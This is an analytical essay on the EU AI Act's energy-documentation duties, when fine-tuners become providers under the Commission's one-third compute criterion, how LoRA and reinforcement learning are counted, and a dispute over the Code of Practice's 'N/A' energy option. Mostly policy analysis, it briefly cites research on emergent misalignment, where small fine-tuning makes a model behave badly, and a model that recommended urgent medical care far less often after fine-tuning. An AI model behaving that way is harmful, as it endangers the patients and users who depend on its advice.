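The wording of Article 1 implies that environmental protection is a fundamental right. If it is, providers of high-risk systems might have to consider the environmental risks of their systems, because they must identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One recital supports this reading, since it refers to a fundamental right to a high level of environmental protection and states that this right should be considered when assessing the severity of a harm.

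The case against this reading is stronger for ordinary electricity use. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats environmental protection as a principle for EU policy and gives individuals no claim against a company. Parliament also tried to name the environment in the rule on risk management, but the final text does not include it. A court would have to read into the rule something legislators considered and left out.

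### What negotiators removed

The EU's AI policy began with broader environmental ambitions than those in the AI Act. Rivero Silva, Chinarro Vadillo and Prieto Andrés (2025) trace them from the European Green Deal, the 2019 climate programme, to the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. The Green Deal mentioned AI mainly as a way to improve energy efficiency and included little about the energy and water that large models use or the electronic waste they create. The White Paper covered AI's own footprint more fully, but Rivero Silva and colleagues conclude that the Act does not fully turn the White Paper's proposals into concrete obligations.

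The Commission's proposal of April 2021 left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes. Parliament's negotiating position, adopted on 14 June 2023, went much further, proposing environmental duties for high-risk systems and for "foundation models", roughly the models that the Act now calls general-purpose.

| Subject | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Must be able to log energy consumption and allow calculation of their environmental impact over the lifecycle | No logging of energy; documentation covers computational resources |
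| Efficiency of foundation models | Developers must use available standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste | No duty to reduce anything |
| Measuring foundation models | Models must allow measurement and logging of energy and resource consumption | Known or estimated energy consumption in the documentation |
| Training computation | Entry in a public EU database | Documentation for authorities on request |
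| Open-source foundation models | Same duties as other models | Exempt unless they have systemic risk |
| Impact assessments by deployers of high-risk systems | Must cover foreseeable harm to the environment | Cover fundamental rights, with no separate entry for the environment |

The duty to reduce energy use that Parliament proposed would have applied only after the relevant standards appeared, and it named no target. Because the standards have progressed slowly, a developer might still have had no binding efficiency duty by late 2026. The proposed logging requirements did not depend on the standards. They would have made providers build in a way to measure energy use from the start, whereas Annex XI allows an estimate afterwards.

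Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. The rules on foundation models had been among the hardest to settle. In November, France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding duties for these models and suggested self-regulation through codes of conduct. The negotiators kept binding duties but limited them mostly to documentation, with stricter rules for models with systemic risk. They negotiated in private, so the published texts do not record why they dropped each energy provision.

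The version that Parliament approved on 13 March 2024, also entitled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), marks its additions to the Commission's proposal in bold italics. The final Act adds an energy entry for models, a request for standards and a regular review to that proposal, but omits every duty to reduce consumption that was in Parliament's earlier position.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

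The 2026 amendment left this framework almost unchanged. It did not alter Article 53, Article 112, the environmental aim in Article 1 or the sustainability clause in Article 95. It also kept the provisions on computation and energy in Annexes IV, XI and XIII.

The changes around these provisions are small. Small mid-caps, the EU's term for companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise, may now use the simplified form for Annex IV. Article 40 gained a paragraph about standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together, but its sentence on energy stayed the same. The largest practical effect is the delay for high-risk systems, which also postpones the duty to document their computational resources.

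### Objections to the design, and the replies

The most basic criticism is that documenting energy consumption does not reduce it. Rivero Silva and colleagues stress that the Act has no direct mechanism to limit energy use. The SDI Alliance, which campaigns for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the list of obligations for AI companies "meager". *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) accepts that the AI Act and related EU laws can promote transparency, but argues that they don't address the market failures behind AI's growing footprint.

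Electricity is a negligible part of the Warsaw company's costs, for example, so the company has no financial reason to choose the method that uses the least electricity. Recording its electricity use in a file that only authorities read would not give it one.

Defenders of the Act's present design can argue that other laws deal with emissions. Power stations in the EU must hold allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU caps the total number of allowances. If a company trains a model on EU electricity, the cap already limits the resulting emissions, and a separate limit on AI might only free allowances for other emitters. This argument is weaker for the many models that companies train outside the EU and then sell in it, and the cap doesn't address pressure on local grids.

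A legal minimum for efficiency would also be hard to define. A limit on energy per FLOP would favour developers with new chips, even if they waste computation. A limit on energy per training token would favour LoRA over full fine-tuning, even when LoRA needs several times as many passes to reach the same quality. A good measure would relate energy to what the finished model can do, but there is no agreed scale for measuring this across all the tasks of a general-purpose model. This is a good reason to delay a limit, but it does not explain why Parliament's logging requirements were removed.

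Critics also object to the secrecy of climate-related disclosures. Alder and colleagues argue for making them public so that customers and researchers can put pressure on companies. In *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), Ebert and colleagues make twelve proposals, grouped under reporting duties, legal clarifications, transparency and accountability, and more far-reaching measures. They also want binding efficiency and renewable energy targets for data centres.

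The main argument for confidentiality is trade secrets, which Article 53(7) expressly protects. A rival that knew a model's training energy and the type of chip could estimate how much computation the training used. If it also knew the number of parameters, it could estimate the amount of training data. These estimates would be rough, since utilisation alone can change the result threefold, but even a rough figure may be sensitive for a leading laboratory. The argument is much weaker for a company's total annual consumption, which combines many models and experiments. The Act could have required companies to publish these totals and give the details only to the authorities.

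Supporters of the exemption for open-source models usually argue that it spares researchers and volunteers an administrative burden. Annex XI as a whole is demanding, since it requires descriptions of design choices, data sources and tests for bias. The energy entry is one of the easiest to complete, because a developer with a cloud bill knows the chip-hours and can estimate the electricity in a few minutes. Legislators could have kept the entries on energy and computation and exempted open-source developers from the rest, which would still have been consistent with the aim of limiting administrative work.

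Another gap is that energy is the only environmental quantity in Annex XI, which has no entry for water, carbon dioxide or chip manufacturing. The energy entry also omits the data centre's location, so a reader cannot convert it into emissions, which can differ more than tenfold between grids for the same electricity use. Standards on "other resources" under Article 40, or a voluntary code, could cover water. Alder and colleagues also criticise the Act for ignoring the indirect emissions of AI applications, such as software that helps a company find more oil. These emissions would be far harder to attribute to a model than its electricity use.

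The last defence is that methods for measuring energy use are immature. The Warsaw company's figure for one run would nearly double if it counted the whole data centre instead of the chip alone, and free measurement software can miss part of a computer's energy use. If authorities published such figures side by side, the company that measured most thoroughly would look the least efficient. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that providers who do not know a model's energy consumption may still use computational resources instead.

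But most of this variation comes from where the measurement starts and stops, which a regulator can decide. Legislators anticipated this problem when they gave the Commission the power to set a measurement method. Better instruments would reduce the remaining error, and providers have more reason to install them once they know which quantity they must report.

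## When someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties

The AI Act requires a model's provider to record its energy consumption. Someone who fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change is large. The European Commission generally considers a change large if the extra training used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Warsaw company's run used about 1/50,000 of that threshold.

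### The one-third criterion

The Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into another, but it does not specify who is then responsible, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission clarified this in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute is an indicative criterion for such a change.

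CMS therefore treat a significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. A modifier below that figure could still be a provider, and one above it could argue that nothing important had changed. The European Commission's own FAQ page is less precise and presents the one-third figure as the rule itself. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

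The Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same data. Someone who fully fine-tunes a model reaches the limit after training it on about a third as many tokens as the original developer used, whatever the model's size.

When a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the threshold for the model's legal category. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models it is 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose.

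| What the modifier knows | Line for the modification | Warsaw company's run as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute of Llama 3.1 8B, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1/50,000 |
| Original compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1/7,000 |
| Original compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | – |

The first row applies to the company because Meta published the parameter and token counts. To cross the threshold, the company would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens instead of 100 million. At the earlier rates, that would take 167,000 H100 chip-hours, $490,000 in rent and 195 megawatt-hours of electricity.

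If Meta had not disclosed its figures, the threshold would fall to about 690 billion tokens. This fallback is nearly always stricter than the main rule, since most general-purpose models took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A company planning a very large run therefore has good reason to ask for the original model's training compute in its contract with the provider.

### Duties that cover only the change

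When a modifier becomes a provider, Recital 109 of the Act limits its duties to the modification. The technical documentation then covers the changes, while the copyright policy and the public summary cover only the data used to make them. If the Warsaw company became a provider, it would presumably record its own 195 megawatt-hours and leave out the roughly 1,700 used in pretraining. A modifier based outside the EU would also need an authorised representative inside it.

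The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has the most advanced capabilities, and so treats it as having systemic risk too. It places the extra duties on the modifier because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so much further training would change the risk. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The modifier can argue that the model does not have the most advanced capabilities, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification.

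Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, also describe a rule in the Commission's earlier consultation draft for modifiers who push an ordinary model over the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier would have become a provider if the original and additional compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The final guidelines have no such rule for modifiers. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total passes 10^25, but the addition is only 22 per cent of the original. The Commission would have to rely on the core test and show that the systemic risk had changed significantly.

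Under the guidelines, the original provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model. Everything the provider does after the start of the main pretraining run, or others do on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission takes this approach because developers retrain, compress and merge models in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle.

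Oddly, this means that whether a fine-tuning run's energy use has to be recorded can depend on who does the training. Meta would have to include the run in its documentation if it fine-tuned Llama on the Polish CVs itself, but no provider of a general-purpose model has to record the same training when the Warsaw company does it.

It may also be unclear who did the fine-tuning. Many companies send their data to a hosted service and never receive the weights. The guidelines leave such cases to be assessed individually, but suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. The original provider might therefore count as the one who modified the model.

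Hacker and Holweg argue that branding can also make a company a provider. The Act makes anyone who puts their own name on an existing high-risk system its provider, and they would extend that rule to general-purpose models. A company that offered an unmodified model under its own name would then take on a provider's duties. The guidelines contain no such rule.

### Which computation counts

The guidelines' annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or when assessing whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative total of nearly all computation that improved the model's capabilities.

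| Included in the cumulative count | May be left out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded examples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged in or started from | Training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate |
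| | Training reward models and critics |
| | Experiments that helped only through what people learned from them |
| | Recomputing activations to save memory |

The annex describes two ways to estimate the total. The architecture-based method is the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The hardware-based method uses

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

The second method's accuracy depends on its figure for utilisation, which the annex assumes to be 50 per cent in its examples. At that rate, Meta's 1.46 million chip-hours give 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.6 times the estimate from parameters and tokens. A modifier who used the higher figure would put the threshold for taking on a provider's duties at 18 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

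One of the annex's examples seems to contain this error. It uses chip-hours to estimate that training a language model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that would have required 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as the largest dataset elsewhere in the annex. The actual utilisation was probably far below 50 per cent. Modifiers who know the number of parameters and tokens should use those instead of chip-hours.

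### What LoRA and reinforcement learning do to the count

The guidelines' formula uses the total number of parameters, so for the example model it gives 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP for LoRA, the same as for full fine-tuning. LoRA trains only about 42 million of those parameters, but each update also requires passes through the fixed weights. Putting only the trained parameters into the formula would therefore give 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute actually used.

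Counting LoRA's operations directly gives 3.2 × 10^18, which is a third below the formula's result and just outside the 30 per cent error the Commission allows. By this count, a company using LoRA would reach the threshold for a provider's duties at about 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A company near the threshold could therefore stay below it by using LoRA and counting operations directly.

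QLoRA doesn't lower the count further, because the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Full checkpointing doesn't raise the count, although it adds a second forward pass and uses more electricity. Using LoRA with checkpointing on a 24 GB card, the company would perform 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP but could report 3.2 × 10^18.

The gap could be much wider for reinforcement learning. PPO takes about 20 FLOP per parameter for each token of an answer when all four models are the same size, or 14 without the critic's training. For a model without systemic risk, a modifier might argue that only the 6 FLOP for training the model itself contribute directly to parameter updates, and that generating and scoring answers do not. The annex leaves this open. The narrow reading would exclude generating answers, which used most of the electricity in the later stages of training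 the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model.

### A modifier above the line

The Commission expected few modifiers to meet the criterion in 2025 and described it as primarily forward-looking. Within a year, the American company Cursor had trained a model that appears to exceed it many times over. *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining it on data with a lot of code, and applied large-scale reinforcement learning.

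According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a Cursor vice president said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from Kimi. Cursor would then have used about three times the compute of Kimi's original training, or nine times the one-third threshold. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's share was 85 per cent, which puts its compute at about 17 times the threshold. These shares may include computation that the guidelines exclude, but probably not enough to bring either model below the threshold.

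Cursor could still argue that a coding model is too narrow to count as general-purpose, but the Commission's final guidelines would make that harder. Hacker and Holweg report that the earlier consultation document gave coding models as an example of narrow ones. They object that code runs products as different as medical devices and trading systems, so a model that writes it can perform many different tasks. The final guidelines treat code as a form of text, and their examples of narrow models include ones for transcription, chess and weather but none for coding.

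If Composer 2.5 is general-purpose, it might also have systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 accounts for 15 per cent of the total compute, so the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Regulators also cannot tell whether a model's maker is a modifier unless they know that the model was built on another one. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and the connection became public after a developer found Kimi's name in an internal identifier.

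### What the criterion gets right, and what it misses

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate its compute before training, without testing the finished model. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes also falls below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. It also counts more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face. Requiring full documentation for each would occupy thousands of small developers and produce more files than the AI Office could read.

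For energy records, the omission matters little as long as runs stay small. If all 80,000 versions had used 3.9 kWh each, like the Warsaw company's, together they would have used 312 megawatt-hours, less than a fifth of the energy used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B. Many probably used more, and companies also fine-tune models they never publish, so the true total could be much higher. But compute is at least a sensible way to decide whose electricity use is worth recording.

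It is a much worse measure of risk. Hacker and Holweg point to research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a small dataset makes a model behave badly in ways unrelated to that data. Narrow changes in behaviour can also be dangerous. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) documents a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning that causes such a drop could easily fall below the one-third threshold.

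The guidelines also do not explain how to treat a series of small runs. Suppose ten companies in turn each add 30 per cent of the original compute and pass the model on. Together they have used three times the compute of the original training, yet none of them has crossed the threshold. Nor is it clear whether one company must add up its own successive runs. Even if its runs were added up, the Warsaw company could retrain every month for 4,000 years without reaching the threshold, but a firm that updates a large model daily would need to know whether they count together.

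### Other ways to draw the line

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) reviews several alternatives. Regulators could cover anyone who fine-tunes on certain types of data, such as material about chemical or biological weapons. That would target dangerous changes, but weapons data is hard to separate from ordinary biology data. Regulators could instead measure how much the model's capabilities improved, but this requires tests and gives an answer only after training. They could also base the rule on how the company releases the model, but developers might then switch to forms of release that the rule does not cover.

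Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add what they call consequence scanning, a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if either test indicated a substantial change. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review. Fine-tuning on news reports about named people might not, because the model could learn to accuse them of crimes. The proposal would catch dangerous runs that fall below the compute threshold, but it would also make the outcome less predictable. Two companies could review the same dataset and reach different conclusions, and each would have an interest in finding no major risk.

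The Commission's research centre also published an external study on measuring changes in behaviour directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose testing both versions in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences:

distance = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

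This measure would help with successive runs. If one run raises a score from 3.0 to 3.4 and the next raises it to 3.8, the two distances of 0.4 add up to the total of 0.8 from the original. If the second run instead reverses the first, a comparison with the original correctly gives zero.

The weakness is that a model can keep its abilities and still behave differently, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge. The model that stopped recommending urgent care might score the same as before in all four areas. They also describe a finer comparison, which gives both versions the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often their answers agree:

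similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Measuring agreement on medical questions could reveal a narrow change, but only if the tester knows which subject to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad measure for general-purpose models and leave the threshold to policymakers.

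The guidelines allow the European Commission to revise its approach as technology and the market change. It does not seem to have done so yet, since its page still offered only the July 2025 documents in late August 2026. A rule for successive runs would be a modest first step, because companies already have the compute figures needed to apply it.

### Fine-tuning part of a high-risk system

The one-third criterion does not affect the rules for high-risk systems. The Warsaw company will have a provider's duties for its CV-ranking tool no matter how little computation the fine-tuning used.

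One of its customers could also become a provider, for example an employer that buys the tool and fine-tunes it further on its own past hiring decisions. Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the modified system is legally a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. The Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, so a short fine-tuning run could be enough if it made the tool discriminate against older applicants.

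Someone can also take on a provider's duties without any training, by changing a system's purpose. Hacker and Holweg argue that an employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its personnel department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if people check the results. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that changes of purpose are especially hard to judge for general-purpose AI, because its intended purpose is less clear.

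The Warsaw company can avoid repeating the assessment every time it retrains if it plans the retraining in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that retraining is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it in the original assessment and described the planned changes in the technical documentation. But the effects of those changes are hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can reliably limit in advance how far fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. The company could more realistically commit to a fixed training procedure, a set of tests for accuracy and discrimination, and minimum scores that every new version must reach.

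The company must also declare the accuracy that users can expect. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* interprets this accuracy as a property of the whole training recipe, because a test of one finished model does not describe the next version. On that reading, the company should train the model several times and report how much the results vary. Five full runs would cost about $50 in hardware rental and use 20 kWh.

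## How providers record energy use, and the dispute over missing figures

Providers of general-purpose models can record energy consumption on the Model Documentation Form, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. They enter the energy used for training in megawatt-hours (MWh), but may write "N/A" if a supplier of computing or hardware has not given them critical information. A member of the European Parliament argues that the AI Act does not allow this omission, and the EU's Ombudsman examined the complaint from February to October 2026.

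### The energy entries

The form is an appendix to the Code's transparency chapter, which AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* dates to 10 July 2025. Oliver and Bommasani, who were chair and vice-chair of the working group behind the chapter, present the form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* as a way to compile what the Act requires in one place. The energy part of the form has four entries.

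| Entry | What the provider enters |
|---|---|
| Energy used for training | A measured or estimated amount in MWh, to at least two significant figures, or "N/A" |
| Method for training energy | How the provider measured or estimated the amount, or what type of information is missing |
| Computation used for inference | The FLOP for a benchmark task, to at least two significant figures |
| Method for inference | The task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and the hardware, such as 64 A100 chips |

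Most estimates are less precise than two significant figures suggest. The earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 350 to 1,700 MWh, and Meta could enter any of them if it described its method. The form recommends about 100 words for that description. Neither the form nor Annex XI of the Act specifies whether failed runs and experiments count.

The AI Office can check the energy figure against the form's section on computational resources. There the provider enters the FLOP used for training, the length of training in calendar days, and the number of "hardware days" for each type of chip. These entries have no "N/A" option. One H100 running for 24 hours makes one H100 day. Meta's 1.46 million chip-hours come to about 6 × 10^4 H100 days, and multiplying by 24 hours and 0.7 kilowatts per chip gives roughly 1,000 MWh.

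### Computation in place of electricity

A footnote in the form adopts the wider reading of Annex XI, which counts inference as well as training in a model's energy consumption. But the provider enters FLOP for inference instead of electricity. According to the footnote, this limits the entry to what depends on the model alone, since energy use during inference also depends on other factors.

This reason is convincing for models that people download. Meta cannot know which chips its users run Llama on or how heavily they use them. The reason is much weaker for models available only through the provider's own service, because the provider chooses the chips, sees the traffic and can meter the electricity. Google's reporting on Gemini prompts suggests that providers can produce such figures.

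Providers can also enter the same FLOP figure for models that use very different amounts of energy to do the same work. Generating 100,000 tokens with the 8-billion-parameter example model takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 8B has about the same number of parameters, so its provider would enter the same figure for 100,000 tokens. In Zschache and Hartwig's tests, however, the reasoning version used about 14 times as much energy to sort a letter, because it wrote far more tokens before answering.

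A benchmark based on a completed task, such as sorting 100 letters, would reveal that difference. The form lets each provider choose the task, so the AI Office can compare two models only if their providers happen to choose similar tasks.

The entry also does not reflect savings from moving less data. A provider that served its model with 4-bit weights would fetch about a quarter as many bytes from memory for each weight, but its FLOP would stay the same. In its later work on measurement, the Commission says a comprehensive picture requires data on electricity consumption as well as computational resources, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

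### What a fine-tuner would enter

The Warsaw company does not have to complete the form for its fine-tuning on 100 million tokens. Suppose instead that it trained Llama 3.1 8B on slightly more than 5 trillion tokens. This would pass the one-third threshold and make the company the provider of a new model. Under the Code, as under the Act, it would have to record only the modification. If the company used 64 H100s, its entries might look like this.

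| Entry | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training time | 1.1 × 10^2 calendar days; 7.0 × 10^3 H100 days |
| Computation used for training | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Energy used for training | 2.0 × 10^2 MWh |
| Method for training energy | Chip-hours at 700 watts, multiplied by 1.4 for the server and 1.2 for the data centre |
| Computation used for inference | 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP |
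| Method for inference | Generating 100,000 tokens on one H100 |

The last two answers would be the same for the original Llama, because fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, even if the company merged a LoRA adapter into the weights.

A modifier uses the "model dependencies" line to list only the names and versions of the general-purpose models it started from, provided they were already on the market. Anyone calculating the total energy used to produce the finished model, about 1,900 MWh in this example, would have to add the company's figure to Meta's. The AI Office could request both records and use the listed names to trace a longer chain of modifications.

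This line would also have mattered for Cursor's Composer 2, which launched without any mention of Kimi K2.5. If the earlier model was on the EU market, a provider in Cursor's position that followed the Code would have to name it to authorities and to companies building on the provider's own model, but not to the public.

### Who can read the answers

The form shows who may receive each piece of information. The energy entries are for the AI Office and national authorities. For some other entries, everyone except the AI Office receives a less precise version.

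| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Training computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days | A range, such as 3 to 6 months | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
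| Model dependencies | Names | Names | Names |

National authorities presumably receive coarser figures to protect trade secrets, but the energy entries partly defeat that purpose. In the example, a national authority would receive the training computation only as an order of magnitude, 10^23 FLOP. But it would also receive the energy figure of 2.0 × 10^2 MWh and the description of the method, from which it could work out the chip-hours and then estimate the computation much more closely.

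Neither the AI Office nor national authorities receive the form automatically. The AI Office must request specific items, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its tasks. National authorities must go through the AI Office. A Polish authority checking the CV-ranking tool might need to know how Meta tested its training data for bias. It would struggle to show that it needed Llama's energy consumption, because the rules for high-risk systems have no entry for energy. The AI Office has a stronger case for requesting that figure, since it supervises the duty to document energy use.

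Recipients must keep the information confidential. Companies that build on a model can ask a signatory for extra information only if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The signatory should normally provide it within 14 days. Information about energy use would rarely meet the condition for a request. Signatories also agree to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market. The Code encourages them to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, but does not require this.

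Outsiders therefore cannot count how many providers have written "N/A" or judge whether their reasons were good, so they cannot easily tell how much the disputed clause matters in practice.

### The complaint

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act throughout the legislative process, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, on 29 July 2025, within three weeks of the Code's publication. According to *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025), he called the exemption a last-minute loophole and argued that it contradicted the Act. He asked the Commission to address the exemption in its adequacy assessment, which checks whether the Code covers the Act's duties.

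On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate, and the "N/A" option stayed in the form. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption breaches the Act's binding text and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (reported in Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

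The Commission told Lagodinsky that its role was limited to deciding whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and did not include amending the Code to match the Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, a legal instrument that would give the Code general validity across the EU.

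The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The case title, listed in the European Ombudsman's *What's new*, refers to how the Commission "assessed energy consumption provisions" of the Code, so the inquiry was about the Commission's conduct rather than any provider's. Anjinho asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy reporting, explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code, and give the reasoning it would use in deciding on an implementing act. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March.

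The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The title of her announcement states the outcome: *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Her conclusions do not bind the Commission and she cannot remove part of the Code, so encouragement alone leaves the "N/A" option in place.

### Whether an estimate can be impossible

Annex XI allows a known or an estimated figure and mentions no other option. Lagodinsky's objection is sound if a provider can always make some estimate, so the dispute depends partly on what a provider can calculate when its suppliers share little information.

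A developer that trains its own model knows the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate the training compute in FLOP. The table applies this method to Llama 3.1 8B as if Meta had rented its computing and lacked some of the details. It counts only the electricity used by the chips.

| What the provider knows about the hardware | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip and chip-hours | Chip-hours × rated power | 1,020 MWh |
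| Type of chip only | Chip-hours from the FLOP at 40% utilisation, × rated power | 350 MWh |
| Neither | The same, for chips from the A100 to the B200 | 220 to 640 MWh |

The estimates become less accurate when less information is available, and the lowest is less than a quarter of the highest. They still show that training used between hundreds of megawatt-hours and about a thousand. If the provider also lacks the data centre's PUE or the power drawn by the rest of the server, it can use typical values and say so under the method.

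Cases in which no estimate is possible are harder to find. One candidate is a company that fine-tunes a closed model through a hosted service and pays by the token. It may not know the number of parameters, the type of chip or the running time. But such a company never controls the weights, so it might not be the provider. Its invoice also gives a rough upper limit on energy use, because a seller normally charges more than it pays for electricity. With electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a bill of $490,000 would put that limit at 2,450 MWh.

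The Code lets a provider write "N/A" only if it cannot estimate the energy because it lacks critical information from a supplier, and the provider must disclose what type of information is missing. Read strictly, this exception is narrower than the word "loophole" suggests and would hardly ever apply to a developer that trained its own model. But the form does not define "critical information". A provider that knew its chip-hours but not the PUE could call the PUE critical and write "N/A", even though it could easily have produced a reasonable estimate.

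A defender of the option could reply that admitting a figure is missing is better than guessing it. Once someone copies an estimate into a table, readers can easily forget how weak its basis is, and an estimate wrong by a factor of four could mislead the Commission when it compares models. The Act also lets the documentation vary with a model's size and risk, which leaves some room for leniency towards small developers.

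Neither argument quite justifies the clause. Providers can already warn about a weak estimate in the method entry, and large developers can use the "N/A" option as well as small ones. The annex explicitly mentions estimates, so legislators evidently preferred an uncertain number to none.

In 2024, well before the Code appeared, Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, said that AI's impact on energy consumption had come up in the negotiations on the Act but that "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024). She added that the Commission was trying to find benchmarks. Her remark applies better to the energy used to run models than to the energy used to train them, which the developers of Olmo 3 were able to measure.

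### Whether the Commission may judge one clause

The Commission has a reasonable point about amendments. Independent experts drafted the Code with companies, researchers and civil society groups, and companies signed that text. If the Commission could rewrite clauses afterwards, signatories would not know what they had agreed to.

But Lagodinsky's first request did not depend on such a power. Assessing the Code's adequacy means determining whether it covers the Act's duties, which requires comparing individual clauses with the Act. Without changing the Code, the Commission could have found it adequate except for the "N/A" option, or stated that a provider using the option might still be in breach.

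The Code supports the second approach, because it states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that wrote "N/A" without good reason could follow the form and still break the law. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines say that for signatories it will focus on whether they adhere to the Code, so a company that uses an option printed in the form may reasonably expect the Commission not to act against it.

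An implementing act might not help. If the Commission used one to approve the Code unchanged, the disputed clause would gain legal weight. Lagodinsky's proposal makes sense only if someone corrects the clause first.

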